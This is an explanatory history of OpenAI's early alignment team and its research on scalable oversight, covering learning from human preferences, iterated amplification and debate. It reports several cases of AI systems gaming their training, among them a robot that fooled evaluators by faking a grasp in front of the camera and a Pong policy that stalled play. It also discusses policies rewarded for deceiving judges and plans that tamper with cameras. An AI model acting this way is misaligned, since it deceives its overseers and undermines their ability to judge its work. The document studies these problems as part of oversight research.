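# OpenAI's first alignment team and its research on overseeing AI, 2017–2021

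## The team and the problem it set out to solve

From 2017 to 2021, a small group of researchers at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, worked on how to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard or too long for people to check. This is a problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want. The group proposed two methods. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with help from copies of the model in training, and the model learns from those answers. In debate, two models argue over a question and a person picks the winner. The group also got reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its output, to work on language models. Some of them helped build the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and by 2021 several had left to start Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center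 (ARC).

### Where a training signal comes from

Training changes a model step by step to improve its score, so something has to produce that score. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by what can produce it. In Go, a program can apply the rules and work out who won. No simple program can judge whether a car is being driven well, so a person has to demonstrate the task or judge the attempts. For some tasks, which they called "beyond human scale", a person working alone can do neither.

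From 2019 on, the group's experiments with models mostly used language models, which learn in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This stage needs no human judgments, because the text itself supplies the right answer. A pretrained model can continue almost any passage plausibly, but this is less useful than it sounds. In *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, a recruiting post from autumn 2020, Christiano wrote that OpenAI's customers would be much better served by a model that tried to help them than by one that tried to predict text from the internet.

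Fine-tuning, the second stage, trains the same model further on far less data for a particular job. Usually the model learns to imitate examples that people have written. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that this method doesn't distinguish serious mistakes from trivial ones, so a model gets no extra penalty for inventing a fact compared with choosing a different synonym from the one in the example. The model also learns to copy bad examples along with good ones.

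Reinforcement learning trains a model without examples. The model tries something (a move in a game, a movement of a robot's joint, a sentence), receives a number called the reward, and changes so that high-reward behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy. When no program can compute the reward, a person could in principle supply it, but a policy may need thousands of hours of practice, which is more than a person can watch. Researchers can instead train a second model, the reward model, on a limited number of human comparisons to predict which output people would prefer. The policy then trains with those predictions as its reward.

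The group's starting point was a test of this idea, run jointly with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and players of Atari games without letting them see any score. The policy began by acting at random. Every so often a person watched two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, marked them as equal, or declined to compare them. The reward model, written $\hat r$, was a neural network fitted to these choices. Its predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 depends on the reward it assigns to each observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$, added up over the clip:

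$$\hat P[\text{clip 1} \succ \text{clip 2}] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds that one beats the other. With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots came close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. Atari was harder, and even with 5,500 comparisons, the policies never got past the first level of Qbert, though they improved substantially at most of the seven games. The method also taught behaviour that had no ready-made score. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*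 (2017) describes the resulting flip as less elegant. Human feedback had also become cheap, at about $36 for 5,000 comparisons at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing in an Atari run.

### When people cannot judge the work

In one variant of the project's experiments, the researchers gathered all their comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. A program that knew the game's true reward made the comparisons in these tests instead of a person, so bad judging cannot explain the result. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the researchers concluded that feedback has to continue while the policy trains.

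The second failure was a mistake by the human evaluators. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved. More comparisons would not have helped, since each would have rewarded the same behavior. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to estimate. But that fix depended on the researchers noticing the false grasp and knowing what a real one looks like. The group spent the next four years on this second kind of failure.

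Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, explained the worry with the example of a physicist who is hired to answer physics questions and paid according to how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist has a reason to be lazy, and to give a wrong answer whenever it sounds better than the right one. The payments would not reveal this, because they are set by the person being fooled. A policy trained with a reward model based on a layperson's approval is in the same position as the physicist. The arrangement works tolerably while the policy knows less physics than its judge, but once it knows a good deal more, it is rewarded for sounding right.

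The example also suggested a way to start experiments before there were models more capable than their supervisors. Researchers could look for a scheme that lets laypeople reliably get honest help from human experts. A similar scheme might then work for training such a model, but if no scheme worked with people, there would be little reason to expect one to work with machines.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) arranged tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. A person can label a photograph, so a model can learn that task by copying. A person may be unable to perform a backflip, or to steer an oddly shaped robot through one, but still recognise a good one. The 2017 experiments dealt with tasks of this kind. Geoffrey Irving, the paper's lead author, said in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019) that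 he is bad at gymnastics but can tell when someone else does a graceful flip. Harder still are tasks where an answer looks fine but contains a flaw too subtle for the person to find. Someone else might point the flaw out, but the supposed flaw might be spurious, and the person might need help to see that as well.

Christiano and colleagues had larger tasks in mind, such as setting economic policy, designing a transit system or managing the security of a big computer network. A model could be trained on actual outcomes, such as economic growth over several years, but feedback would come so rarely that it would learn very slowly. In practice people use a proxy, something easy to measure that usually tracks what they want. User satisfaction, for example, is a reasonable proxy for whether a service does people good, but a system trained hard enough to maximise it might deceive users or manipulate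 them into giving high ratings. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

The problem can arise even when the machine is no smarter than a person. Irving brought up a well-known experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with pairs of résumés, identical except that one name sounded white and the other black. The résumés with white-sounding names got significantly more callbacks. A reward model trained on those employers' decisions would presumably learn their prejudice too, and again more data would not remove it. Irving hoped that a system could improve employers' judgment by pointing out the possible bias and steering them towards education and experience.

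That hope rests on an assumption, which Irving stated openly, that someone very smart who has a better way to answer a question should have some way to explain their reasons. He did not expect "magic in decision making", but he granted that the explanation might be hard to produce and that the reasons a system offers may not be the ones that led it to its answer. The deepest uncertainty in the programme is probably whether good reasons can always be broken down into pieces that an ordinary person can follow. Amplification and debate both depend on this being possible, at least for most questions that matter.

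Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge reliably without help. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) traced the term to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Amodei and Christiano wrote with four others. Wu and colleagues gave the example of a model that summarises an entire sub-field of science. A person would need great expertise and a great deal of time to judge the summary.

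### Who was on the team

OpenAI had no single, fixed alignment team in these years, and the names change from one document to the next. Dario Amodei was there before Christiano. In a 2017 interview, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours introduced Amodei as one of OpenAI's first machine-learning researchers. Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and went on to alignment research at OpenAI, according to the podcast AXRP (2021). The preference paper had three authors from OpenAI (Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown) and three from DeepMind (Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg). OpenAI presented the project as typical of its "safety team" when it announced the work in June 2017.

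Irving had joined by May 2018, when the debate paper came out. He had previously worked on proving theorems with neural networks at Google Brain, and on computational physics and geometry for employers including Pixar. Buck Shlegeris co-wrote the amplification paper that October. Daniel Ziegler, who had dropped out of a machine-learning doctorate at Stanford, was an engineer at OpenAI by November, when Wiblin and Harris (2018) published *PhD or programming?*, an interview with him. Nisan Stiennon and Jeff Wu first appear as his co-authors in September 2019, on *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the group's first paper about training a language model this way.

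The name "Reflection" was in use by the second half of 2019. Beth Barnes and colleagues signed their account of debates between people as "Reflection-Humans". They listed Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving as the main researchers and separately thanked others on the Reflection team. In September 2019 Bergal still used the older name, placing Christiano on "the safety team" in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*. A later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, refers to OpenAI's safety teams in the plural. Reflection was most likely one part of a wider safety effort.

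Accounts of who led the team also differ. The OpenAI Foundation, which appointed Christiano to its board in September 2026, credits him with leading alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. This is a simplification, since Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he led the Reflection team. Christiano's recollection is consistent with Irving's. In *AMA* (2021), a question-and-answer session, he said he would probably have left OpenAI earlier if Irving's departure had not left him managing the alignment team. Irving was still working on the debate experiments in the second half of 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues name Christiano as team lead in September 2020, so the change probably came between those dates.

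The same 2020 paper has the clearest list of members, marking seven of its nine authors as belonging to the Reflection team: Stiennon, Ouyang, Wu, Ziegler, Ryan Lowe, Chelsea Voss and Christiano. In his recruiting post that autumn, Christiano also put the team at seven, sought one or two more members, and mentioned about 70 other people who supplied the human input to training. Hilton, then an OpenAI employee, confirms in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) that the team had seven members at the end of 2020 and adds that it later became the Alignment team. By September 2021 it was publishing under that name, and Wu and colleagues list Christiano and Leike as its managers. Leike had by then moved from DeepMind to OpenAI.

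Seven people are too few for a history of the work, though. The count leaves out Barnes, who did much of the research on debates between people. According to *Beth Barnes*, a short biography from METR, the organisation she later founded, she evaluated scalable oversight techniques at OpenAI. In December 2020 she and Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion that contain a flaw neither debater can locate. The count also leaves out Amodei and Alec Radford, the 2020 paper's two remaining authors, who helped build OpenAI's language models. William Saunders joined the work late in the period and is not an author of any of the papers below. Hilton counts the researchers under Chris Olah, who studied the inner workings of neural networks, separately. Authorship is a better guide to the group than any team list, and the main publications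 are listed below.

| Date | Authors | Title |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* |
| May 2018 | Irving and colleagues | *AI safety via debate* |
| October 2018 | Christiano and colleagues | *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* |
| September 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* |
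| February 2020 | Barnes and colleagues | *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* |
| September 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* |
| December 2020 | Barnes and Christiano | *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* |
| September 2021 | Wu and colleagues | *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* |

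## Iterated amplification: training a model on a person helped by its copies

A person who cannot do a whole task may still know how to divide it up. In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), Christiano and Amodei explained how to train a model on that ability, using the example of guarding a large computer network. Nobody can manage every detail of that job, but a person can divide it into thinking about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Each part can be divided again until the questions are as small as whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. The person has to be able to divide any piece of the task into smaller ones and handle the smallest pieces alone.

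Iterated amplification relies on a hypothesis called factored cognition, which holds that many small pieces of reasoning can together answer a hard question, even if whoever does each piece sees little of the context. For instance, someone might work out what to ask about a hundred-page design document without reading all of it. Where the hypothesis fails, the person and the model's copies will do no better together than a single copy, and further training will stop improving the model.

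### How the training works

In the October 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues wrote $H$ for the human expert and $X$ for the model in training. $H$ receives a question that may be too hard to answer alone and asks a copy of $X$ a subquestion that would help. After reading the reply, $H$ asks another, and after a fixed number of subquestions, $H$ answers the original question. They called the combination of the person and the copies $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$. $X$ then learns to reproduce the combination's answers, just as it would ordinarily learn from answers $H$ wrote alone.

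At first $X$ replies at random, but $H$ can still answer the easiest questions unaided, and $X$ learns to copy those answers. $H$ then gets sensible replies to easy subquestions and can use them to answer slightly harder questions, which $X$ also learns to answer. Throughout training, $H$ helped by copies of $X$ stays modestly better than $X$ alone, and the answers $X$ learns to copy improve as $X$ does.

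Even if ten copies working together did only 10% better than one, $X$ could still learn from them. Christiano and colleagues also expected copies to be easier to coordinate than a team of people, since copies can work one after another and have no office politics.

People's time is expensive, so a second model, $H'$, learns to imitate $H$. It only has to learn how $H$ picks subquestions and puts the replies together, which should take much less data than learning to answer the questions outright. Four processes then run in parallel:

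1. $H$ answers a sample of questions with the help of $X$, and the system records each subquestion, each reply and the final answer.
2. $H'$ trains on these records to predict what $H$ will do.
3. $H'$ takes the place of $H$, and $\mathrm{Amplify}^{H'}(X)$ answers a much larger number of questions.
4. $X$ trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

$H$ has to keep contributing, because the replies change as $X$ improves and $H'$ needs to see how $H$ responds to the new ones.

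After training, $X$ answers questions by itself. If all goes well, its answers approximate those that an exponentially large team of copies of $H$ would give. The tree of subquestions exists only during training, and even then $H$ or $H'$ breaks each question down by a single level. The depth comes from repeating this as $X$ improves. The trained model may solve the task in a way quite unlike this decomposition. Christiano and colleagues considered this an advantage, since solving the parts of a problem independently can be much less efficient than solving it as a whole. The drawback is that the subquestions don't show how the model reaches its answers.

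AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, learned in a similar way. It searched ahead from a position to find better moves than its neural network would have picked alone, then trained the network on the results of the search. Unlike Go, where the rules determine who won, iterated amplification has no external test of whether an answer is good. The only standard is how $H$ divides questions and combines replies.

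That standard includes values as well as facts. $H$ might compare two designs for a transit system by asking which is more useful, what each would cost, and what could go wrong. To combine the replies, $H$ has to decide which risks are acceptable and how to weigh costs today against costs in thirty years. The hope was that $X$ would learn these judgments along with its competence. In debate, by contrast, the debaters answer the subquestions themselves, and each defends a position.

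### A worked example

One of the paper's test tasks is simple enough to follow by hand. A permutation $\sigma$ is a fixed rule for shuffling a set of items, and $\sigma^{13}(x)$ is the place where item $x$ ends up after thirteen shuffles. The model sees the rule and has to answer questions about $\sigma^k(x)$ for values of $k$ from 2 to 63. To break a question down, $H$ roughly halves the exponent:

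$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)))$$

So $\sigma^{13}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^6(\sigma^6(x)))$. In turn $\sigma^6(x) = \sigma^3(\sigma^3(x))$, and $\sigma^3(x)$ is just $\sigma$ applied three times.

In an example with eight items, the shuffle $\sigma$ sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 7 and 7 back to 1. The other three items form a separate loop that doesn't matter here. $H$ can look up the result of a single shuffle and always gets it right, but has to rely on $X$ for the result of more than one.

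| Question | What $H$ does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma^3(1)$ | Looks up $\sigma(1)=3$, $\sigma(3)=5$, $\sigma(5)=2$ | 2 |
| $\sigma^6(1)$ | Asks $X$ for $\sigma^3(1)$ and gets 2, then asks for $\sigma^3(2)$ and gets 3 | 3 |
| $\sigma^{13}(1)$ | Asks $X$ for $\sigma^6(1)$ and gets 3, asks for $\sigma^6(3)$ and gets 5, then looks up $\sigma(5)=2$ | 2 |

The rows follow the order of learning. Squares and cubes need no help from $X$, so the combination gets them right almost immediately. Once $X$ has learned to give those answers directly, powers from 4 to 7 become possible, then 8 to 15, and so on up to 63. By the time $H$ is asked for $\sigma^{13}(1)$, two subquestions and one look-up are enough. Without a trained $X$, the same recursion would take thirteen look-ups, which is no better than following the shuffle thirteen times.

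### What the experiment tested

Christiano and colleagues ran this task and four others of the same kind. In one, the model had to find the value of a variable defined by a chain of 64 assignments. In the other three, it had to add up a function's values over all inputs that fit a pattern, find which labelled tree a point belongs to, and find the shortest path through a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links.

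In the shortest-path task, one of the subquestions is the original question itself. To find the first step on the way from $x$ to $y$, $H$ asks $X$ for that step, gets a second candidate (by asking again or by picking a neighbour of $x$ at random), and keeps whichever one $X$ rates as closer to $y$. Comparing two candidates works slightly better than trusting one, and the method needs only a slight improvement.

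In all five tasks, $H$ was a short program written by the researchers. Training called it about 6,000 times for the assignments, 7,000 for the permutations, 10,000 for the patterns, 20,000 for the trees and 24,000 for the shortest paths. The researchers also trained the same kind of model on correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. Compared with this, amplification solved the tasks with at worst a modest slowdown. It needed about twice as much computation per question, because producing each training answer required calling both $X$ and $H'$ three to ten times.

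The few thousand examples in these figures are only part of what $X$ learned from. It also trained on a huge number of questions whose answers came from $H'$ and earlier versions of $X$. The method reduces the work needed from an outside expert, which is the expensive part if the expert is a person.

In the permutation task, accuracy dropped only slightly from each level to the next, although errors could in principle build up quickly. Suppose $X$ answers 99% of questions correctly at one level, and each question at the next level depends on two such answers. If the errors were independent and simply accumulated, accuracy would fall to about 98% one level up and about 72% after five. The drop was probably slight in part because a network can often learn the underlying rule from mostly right answers, even with scattered wrong ones among them. The program could also return a question mark when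 the replies contradicted each other. But $X$ would learn a consistent error just as readily as the correct rule, and a question mark helps only if $H$ notices that something is wrong.

No human decomposed any of the tasks, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments did not settle whether people can break down realistic problems, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions people would produce. The tasks all had known correct answers, which made success easy to measure, but the intended uses lack such answers. The training questions also have to cover every subquestion that might come up. The researchers could arrange this in advance for shuffles and networks, but for a transit system somebody would have to work out what the subquestions are. OpenAI described the idea as "in its very early stages" and planned to use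 people later.

### Do small pieces add up to expert thought?

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested this with people. Participants first broke down tasks, but according to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), they later broke down the evaluation of an expert's work instead. William Saunders, one of the researchers, later joined the OpenAI group's work.

In Ought's (2020) experiment, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then backed the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw a single step of this argument and never read the review. Judges made 2,722 judgments across 49 arguments. Those who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. Step-by-step judging, with the cut-offs chosen afterwards to give the best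 result, accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. With other cut-offs, accuracy fell as low as 55%, and judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

Some of the errors came from breaking the task into parts. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The review called the activists "kids" and "brats", which seems to support the claim, but signs that they were older were scattered through the text and hard to fit into a short quotation. The arguments were at most two levels deep, and larger ones might have done better, as Ought expected. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of amplification, commented on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find no later ones.

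Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thought the assumption would fail well before expert level. He explained his objections in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies. It was written before the October paper and responds to Christiano's earlier blog posts.

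Yudkowsky asked how a system of agents that each last one day could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on fairly advanced calculus. Each agent starts out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra within its day. He thought they could succeed only by carrying out by rote the steps of a program that none of them understood. Christiano replied that they disagreed about whether thinking can be decomposed, and that experiments on simpler tasks could settle the question. He believed such systems could manage even harder tasks than Yudkowsky's example.

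One commenter on the post accepted that 100,000 scientists thinking for a week each could plausibly match one scientist thinking for a year, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one with a week, unless they became "human transistors". The time each person has seems to matter here. In a week someone can absorb what others have found and add to it, while in ten minutes there may be no time to understand the problem. Christiano answered that understanding can itself be distributed, with one person responsible for one part of a theory and another for the rest.

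He conceded that a skill is harder to reproduce when someone has learned it through years of practice and can use it but cannot explain it. Asking that person small questions won't reveal the skill. The system would have to learn it again from data, and it was unclear whether a system of small pieces could always do that. Christiano also thought there was a good chance of persuasive demonstrations within a year or two. When a reader asked two years later whether there had been any, he said he was happy with the progress overall but that it was "much slower than I had hoped".

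### Do good parts make a good whole?

Yudkowsky argued that even if the pieces did add up to something very capable, it would not inherit the good intentions of the people inside it. He borrowed the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating symbols, and the room gives fluent replies in Chinese. If one of those replies is a dinner order, the person inside can't make it reflect their own taste in food. Similarly, kind people who each handle one message in a vast calculation can't steer the calculation if none of them knows its purpose.

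Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but said his argument didn't depend on it. In his view, a system becomes misaligned because something in it is optimising for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no such optimising, combine them in ways that make them more capable without introducing it, and repeat. He accepted that if the combination began searching for whatever its members would approve of most, it might learn to fool them, and "then we're back to square one". When one commenter accused him of claiming to have removed the pressure towards misalignment, he answered that removing it was the goal.

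This reply leaves a lot of work to do, because someone has to know that each new combination is free of harmful optimisation. In a large tree, the pressure can also arise without any ill intent. People pass up the answers that convince them, so answers that are more convincing than correct tend to get further. The OpenAI group later found in its debate experiments that a bad breakdown of a problem can be impossible to spot, even for experts who suspect one.

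Yudkowsky also pointed out that the loop has no outside check. He imagined a network that plays Go slightly better the longer it runs, and a second network trained to jump straight to the state the first would reach after a hundred steps. If the first network stops improving at some point, repeating this training will not produce ever-better play, and nothing in the procedure would reveal that the improvement had stopped. Christiano agreed that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he thought this was good enough because people would eventually reach good answers to the questions they face.

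### Does training produce the intended imitator?

Yudkowsky liked the proposal's use of imitation. He called one difficulty with ordinary reward training "X-and-only-X". It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to test whether it also does something else, such as using the computer's memory to send out phone signals. Reward training can check only whether the cube is solved. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid the problem, because its output would have exactly the same properties as the person's.

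Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could get an exact imitation safely. Imitating a Go master so well that a scholar couldn't tell the difference is harder than beating him. A model that could imitate people this closely would already be extremely capable, and its makers would need some other reason to trust it. With a looser imitation, safety would depend on how it differed from the original. He was comfortable with a copy of Christiano that was five IQ points less intelligent and otherwise identical, but a copy that merely passed for human would give no protection against harms that people cannot detect.

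Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He hoped a smarter overseer, built by amplification, would inspect the workings of the model being trained and catch harmful side effects. He also wanted methods for finding the situations in which a model would behave badly, or for showing that there were none. If Yudkowsky could convince him that either was impossible, he wrote, "I'll be largely convinced that I'm doomed." He had become pessimistic about an earlier idea, which was to train a million different predictors and catch the dishonest ones by comparing their outputs. He also thought that even a tenfold slowdown would leave a safe method almost no chance against unsafe competitors.

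Yudkowsky's objection is strongest here, because amplification provides neither of the safeguards in Christiano's reply. The October experiments can't address it, since they used small models on puzzles with known answers. So amplification was only one part of a larger plan, and the two men disagreed about how hard the rest would be. Yudkowsky concluded that the plan would work only for someone who already had an aligned superintelligence. Christiano thought the remaining problems were hard but that other approaches would face them too, and he felt he was making steady progress on them. Yudkowsky still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

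### What became of the method

Christiano himself later recalled that by early 2018, months before the paper came out, he already thought the approach needed more fundamental ingredients. By 2020 he thought amplification or debate alone was unlikely to solve the alignment problem, because a model may acquire knowledge that no tree of subquestions would bring out. For example, a model that predicts what someone will say next may depend on a good representation of what that person is thinking, without being trained to report it honestly.

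He worked on this problem next. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) considered a model that predicts what cameras will show. A plan that tampers with the cameras could look excellent on screen while things go badly wrong, and the model might contain information about this that its predictions don't reveal. At OpenAI, meanwhile, the team still broke tasks into parts in its 2021 work on summarising books, this time with people supplying the feedback.

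By 2025, researchers mostly cited iterated amplification as an early proposal in a field that had since grown. *Scalable Oversight*, a reference page last edited in December 2025, still lists it, along with debate, as one type of scalable oversight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) mentions it among earlier work, then presents a different approach that applies statistical guarantees to AI agents after training.

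*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) addresses the method more directly. It argues that human decomposition is hard to scale to complex tasks, and proposes training a strong model to break tasks into parts that a human-level AI can easily judge. Christiano and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2018, writing that a sophisticated enough $X$ might eventually choose the subquestions itself. Human skill at decomposition would then no longer limit the method. But in the original scheme, the person's choice of subquestions also showed the model what to aim for, so letting the model choose them requires another way to know that it has divided the problem fairly.

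## Debate: two models argue before a human judge

Amplification relies on a person to think of the right subquestions. Geoffrey Irving doubted that people could do this reliably. In debate, the job falls to an opponent, who wins by finding the weak point. Irving told the Future of Life Institute in a 2019 interview that he came to the idea by considering what to do when a model's answers are too hard to judge. Researchers could train a second model to explain them, but its explanations might also be too hard to judge, which would call for a third model to explain those, and he could see no end to the chain. Then AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program for Go, showed how strong a system could become at a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Irving realised that the chain would become a game of this kind if the second model looked for flaws in the answer and the third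 looked for flaws in those criticisms.

### The rules of the game

Irving and colleagues published the proposal in May 2018. The simplest version has five steps:

1. Two agents see the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent won.
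5. The game is zero-sum, so each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge follows an instruction such as choosing the agent "who said the most useful true thing". One network can play both sides, as AlphaZero does in Go. Because people's time is limited, a reward model judges most of the training debates. After training, a user can take the answer from step 2 without running the debate.

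The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, an agent that lies will tend to lose to one that exposes the lie, and training will push both towards honesty. Unlike lawyers, the agents choose what to argue for, so neither has to defend a falsehood, and if honesty wins they may well give the same answer. Irving and colleagues regarded the claim as an empirical question, to be settled separately for each kind of task, and did not try to prove it for human judges.

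The game can also handle answers too long for the judge to read. Irving gave the example of asking two agents to write a book on metaethics. If one hides a malicious argument in the middle of 300 pages, the other only has to point to that passage. An agent that expects this has a reason to write the best book it can from the start.

### One line of argument in place of a whole tree

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after any of these statements would miss something, so the debate continues until one agent can say nothing more that could change the judge's mind, and resigns.

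A full comparison would also cover the beaches, the weather in February and every other destination. All the possible points and replies form an enormous tree, and a debate follows a single path through it. That path is evidence about the rest of the tree because each agent chooses its points to defeat the other. Bob looks for the objection that would most damage Alice's answer. If he is good at this and his best objection fails, the others would probably have failed too. Similarly, an amateur who doesn't understand the moves can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game to the end.

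This only works if the agents stick to their answers. If Alice had switched to Hawaii in response to Bali, she should lose, because Bali already beat Alaska. The judge also has to accept that one refuted point can decide the debate, even if the agent's other points still stand. Irving and colleagues expected people to find this unnatural. Someone who hears one moving argument and one misleading one from the same side may still believe the moving one.

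Some good arguments consist of many weak pieces of evidence, and an opponent could attack any one of them. The researchers suggested that agents state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the agent had overstated it. They also noted that people are often bad at judging arguments about probabilities.

### From P to PSPACE

To find out how much a debate could settle in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. In complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, the problems such a program can solve by itself make up the class P. A model trained to copy $H$'s answers can solve no problems outside P.

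NP contains the problems for which such a program can check a proposed solution. Filling in a very large sudoku may be extremely hard, but checking a completed grid is quick. Similarly, a single agent trained by reinforcement learning searches for a solution $x$ to the question $q$, and $H$ only has to recognise a good one. The answer is yes if $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, meaning that $H$ accepts some $x$.

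If Bob can reply with a statement $y$, the formula becomes $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$. Alice needs a statement $x$ that $H$ accepts no matter how Bob replies. Each further statement adds another "there is" for Alice or "for all" for Bob.

| Who speaks | What decides the answer | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $H(q)$ | P |
| One agent | $\exists x\, H(q,x)$ | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P, the next level above NP |
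| Alice and Bob in turn, for polynomially many statements | $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,\ldots)$ | PSPACE |

PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question, however long the computation takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. The paper proves that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer.

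The proof is short because it relies on an established result that any yes-or-no question in PSPACE can be rewritten as a formula like the one in the last row, with alternating choices and a quick check at the end. Alice makes the "there is" choices and Bob makes the "for all" choices. Alice can win whatever Bob does if the formula is true, and Bob can win whatever Alice does if it is false. The winner under perfect play therefore reveals the answer, although $H$ could never have worked through all the possible debates.

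Counting primes shows how this works. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to seven, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half the same way.

| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Where Bob points |
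|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 8–11, 1 in 12–15 | 8–11 |
| 8–11 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 8–9, 1 in 10–11 | 8–9 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 0 | 8 is not prime, 9 is | 9 |

After four halvings, Alice is committed to the claim that 9 is prime. The judge divides 9 by 3, and she loses. The halving would have led to the extra prime wherever she hid it. If she had said six, she could have given true counts at every step, and Bob would have had no winning move.

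The saving is greater with larger numbers. There are about $10^{30}$ numbers below $2^{100}$, but 100 halvings are enough to narrow a dispute about how many of them are prime to a single number. The judge checks some additions and then tests whether that number is prime.

Bob's part is much harder, since he has to know which half Alice has miscounted. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge is slow but never makes a mistake. Real models and people meet none of these conditions, and Irving and colleagues presented the result as an analogy. In an example Irving gave later, Alice falsely claims that there are no black swans, and she wins because Bob can't find the only one. The OpenAI group ran into the same problem when it encountered obfuscated arguments. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates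 that the side with the correct answer can win with limited computation.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

In 2018 no language model could hold a serious debate, so the paper's experiment used pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole picture, and the judge saw only the few pixels they revealed. The researchers described this as replacing a debater that "thinks better" with one that "knows more".

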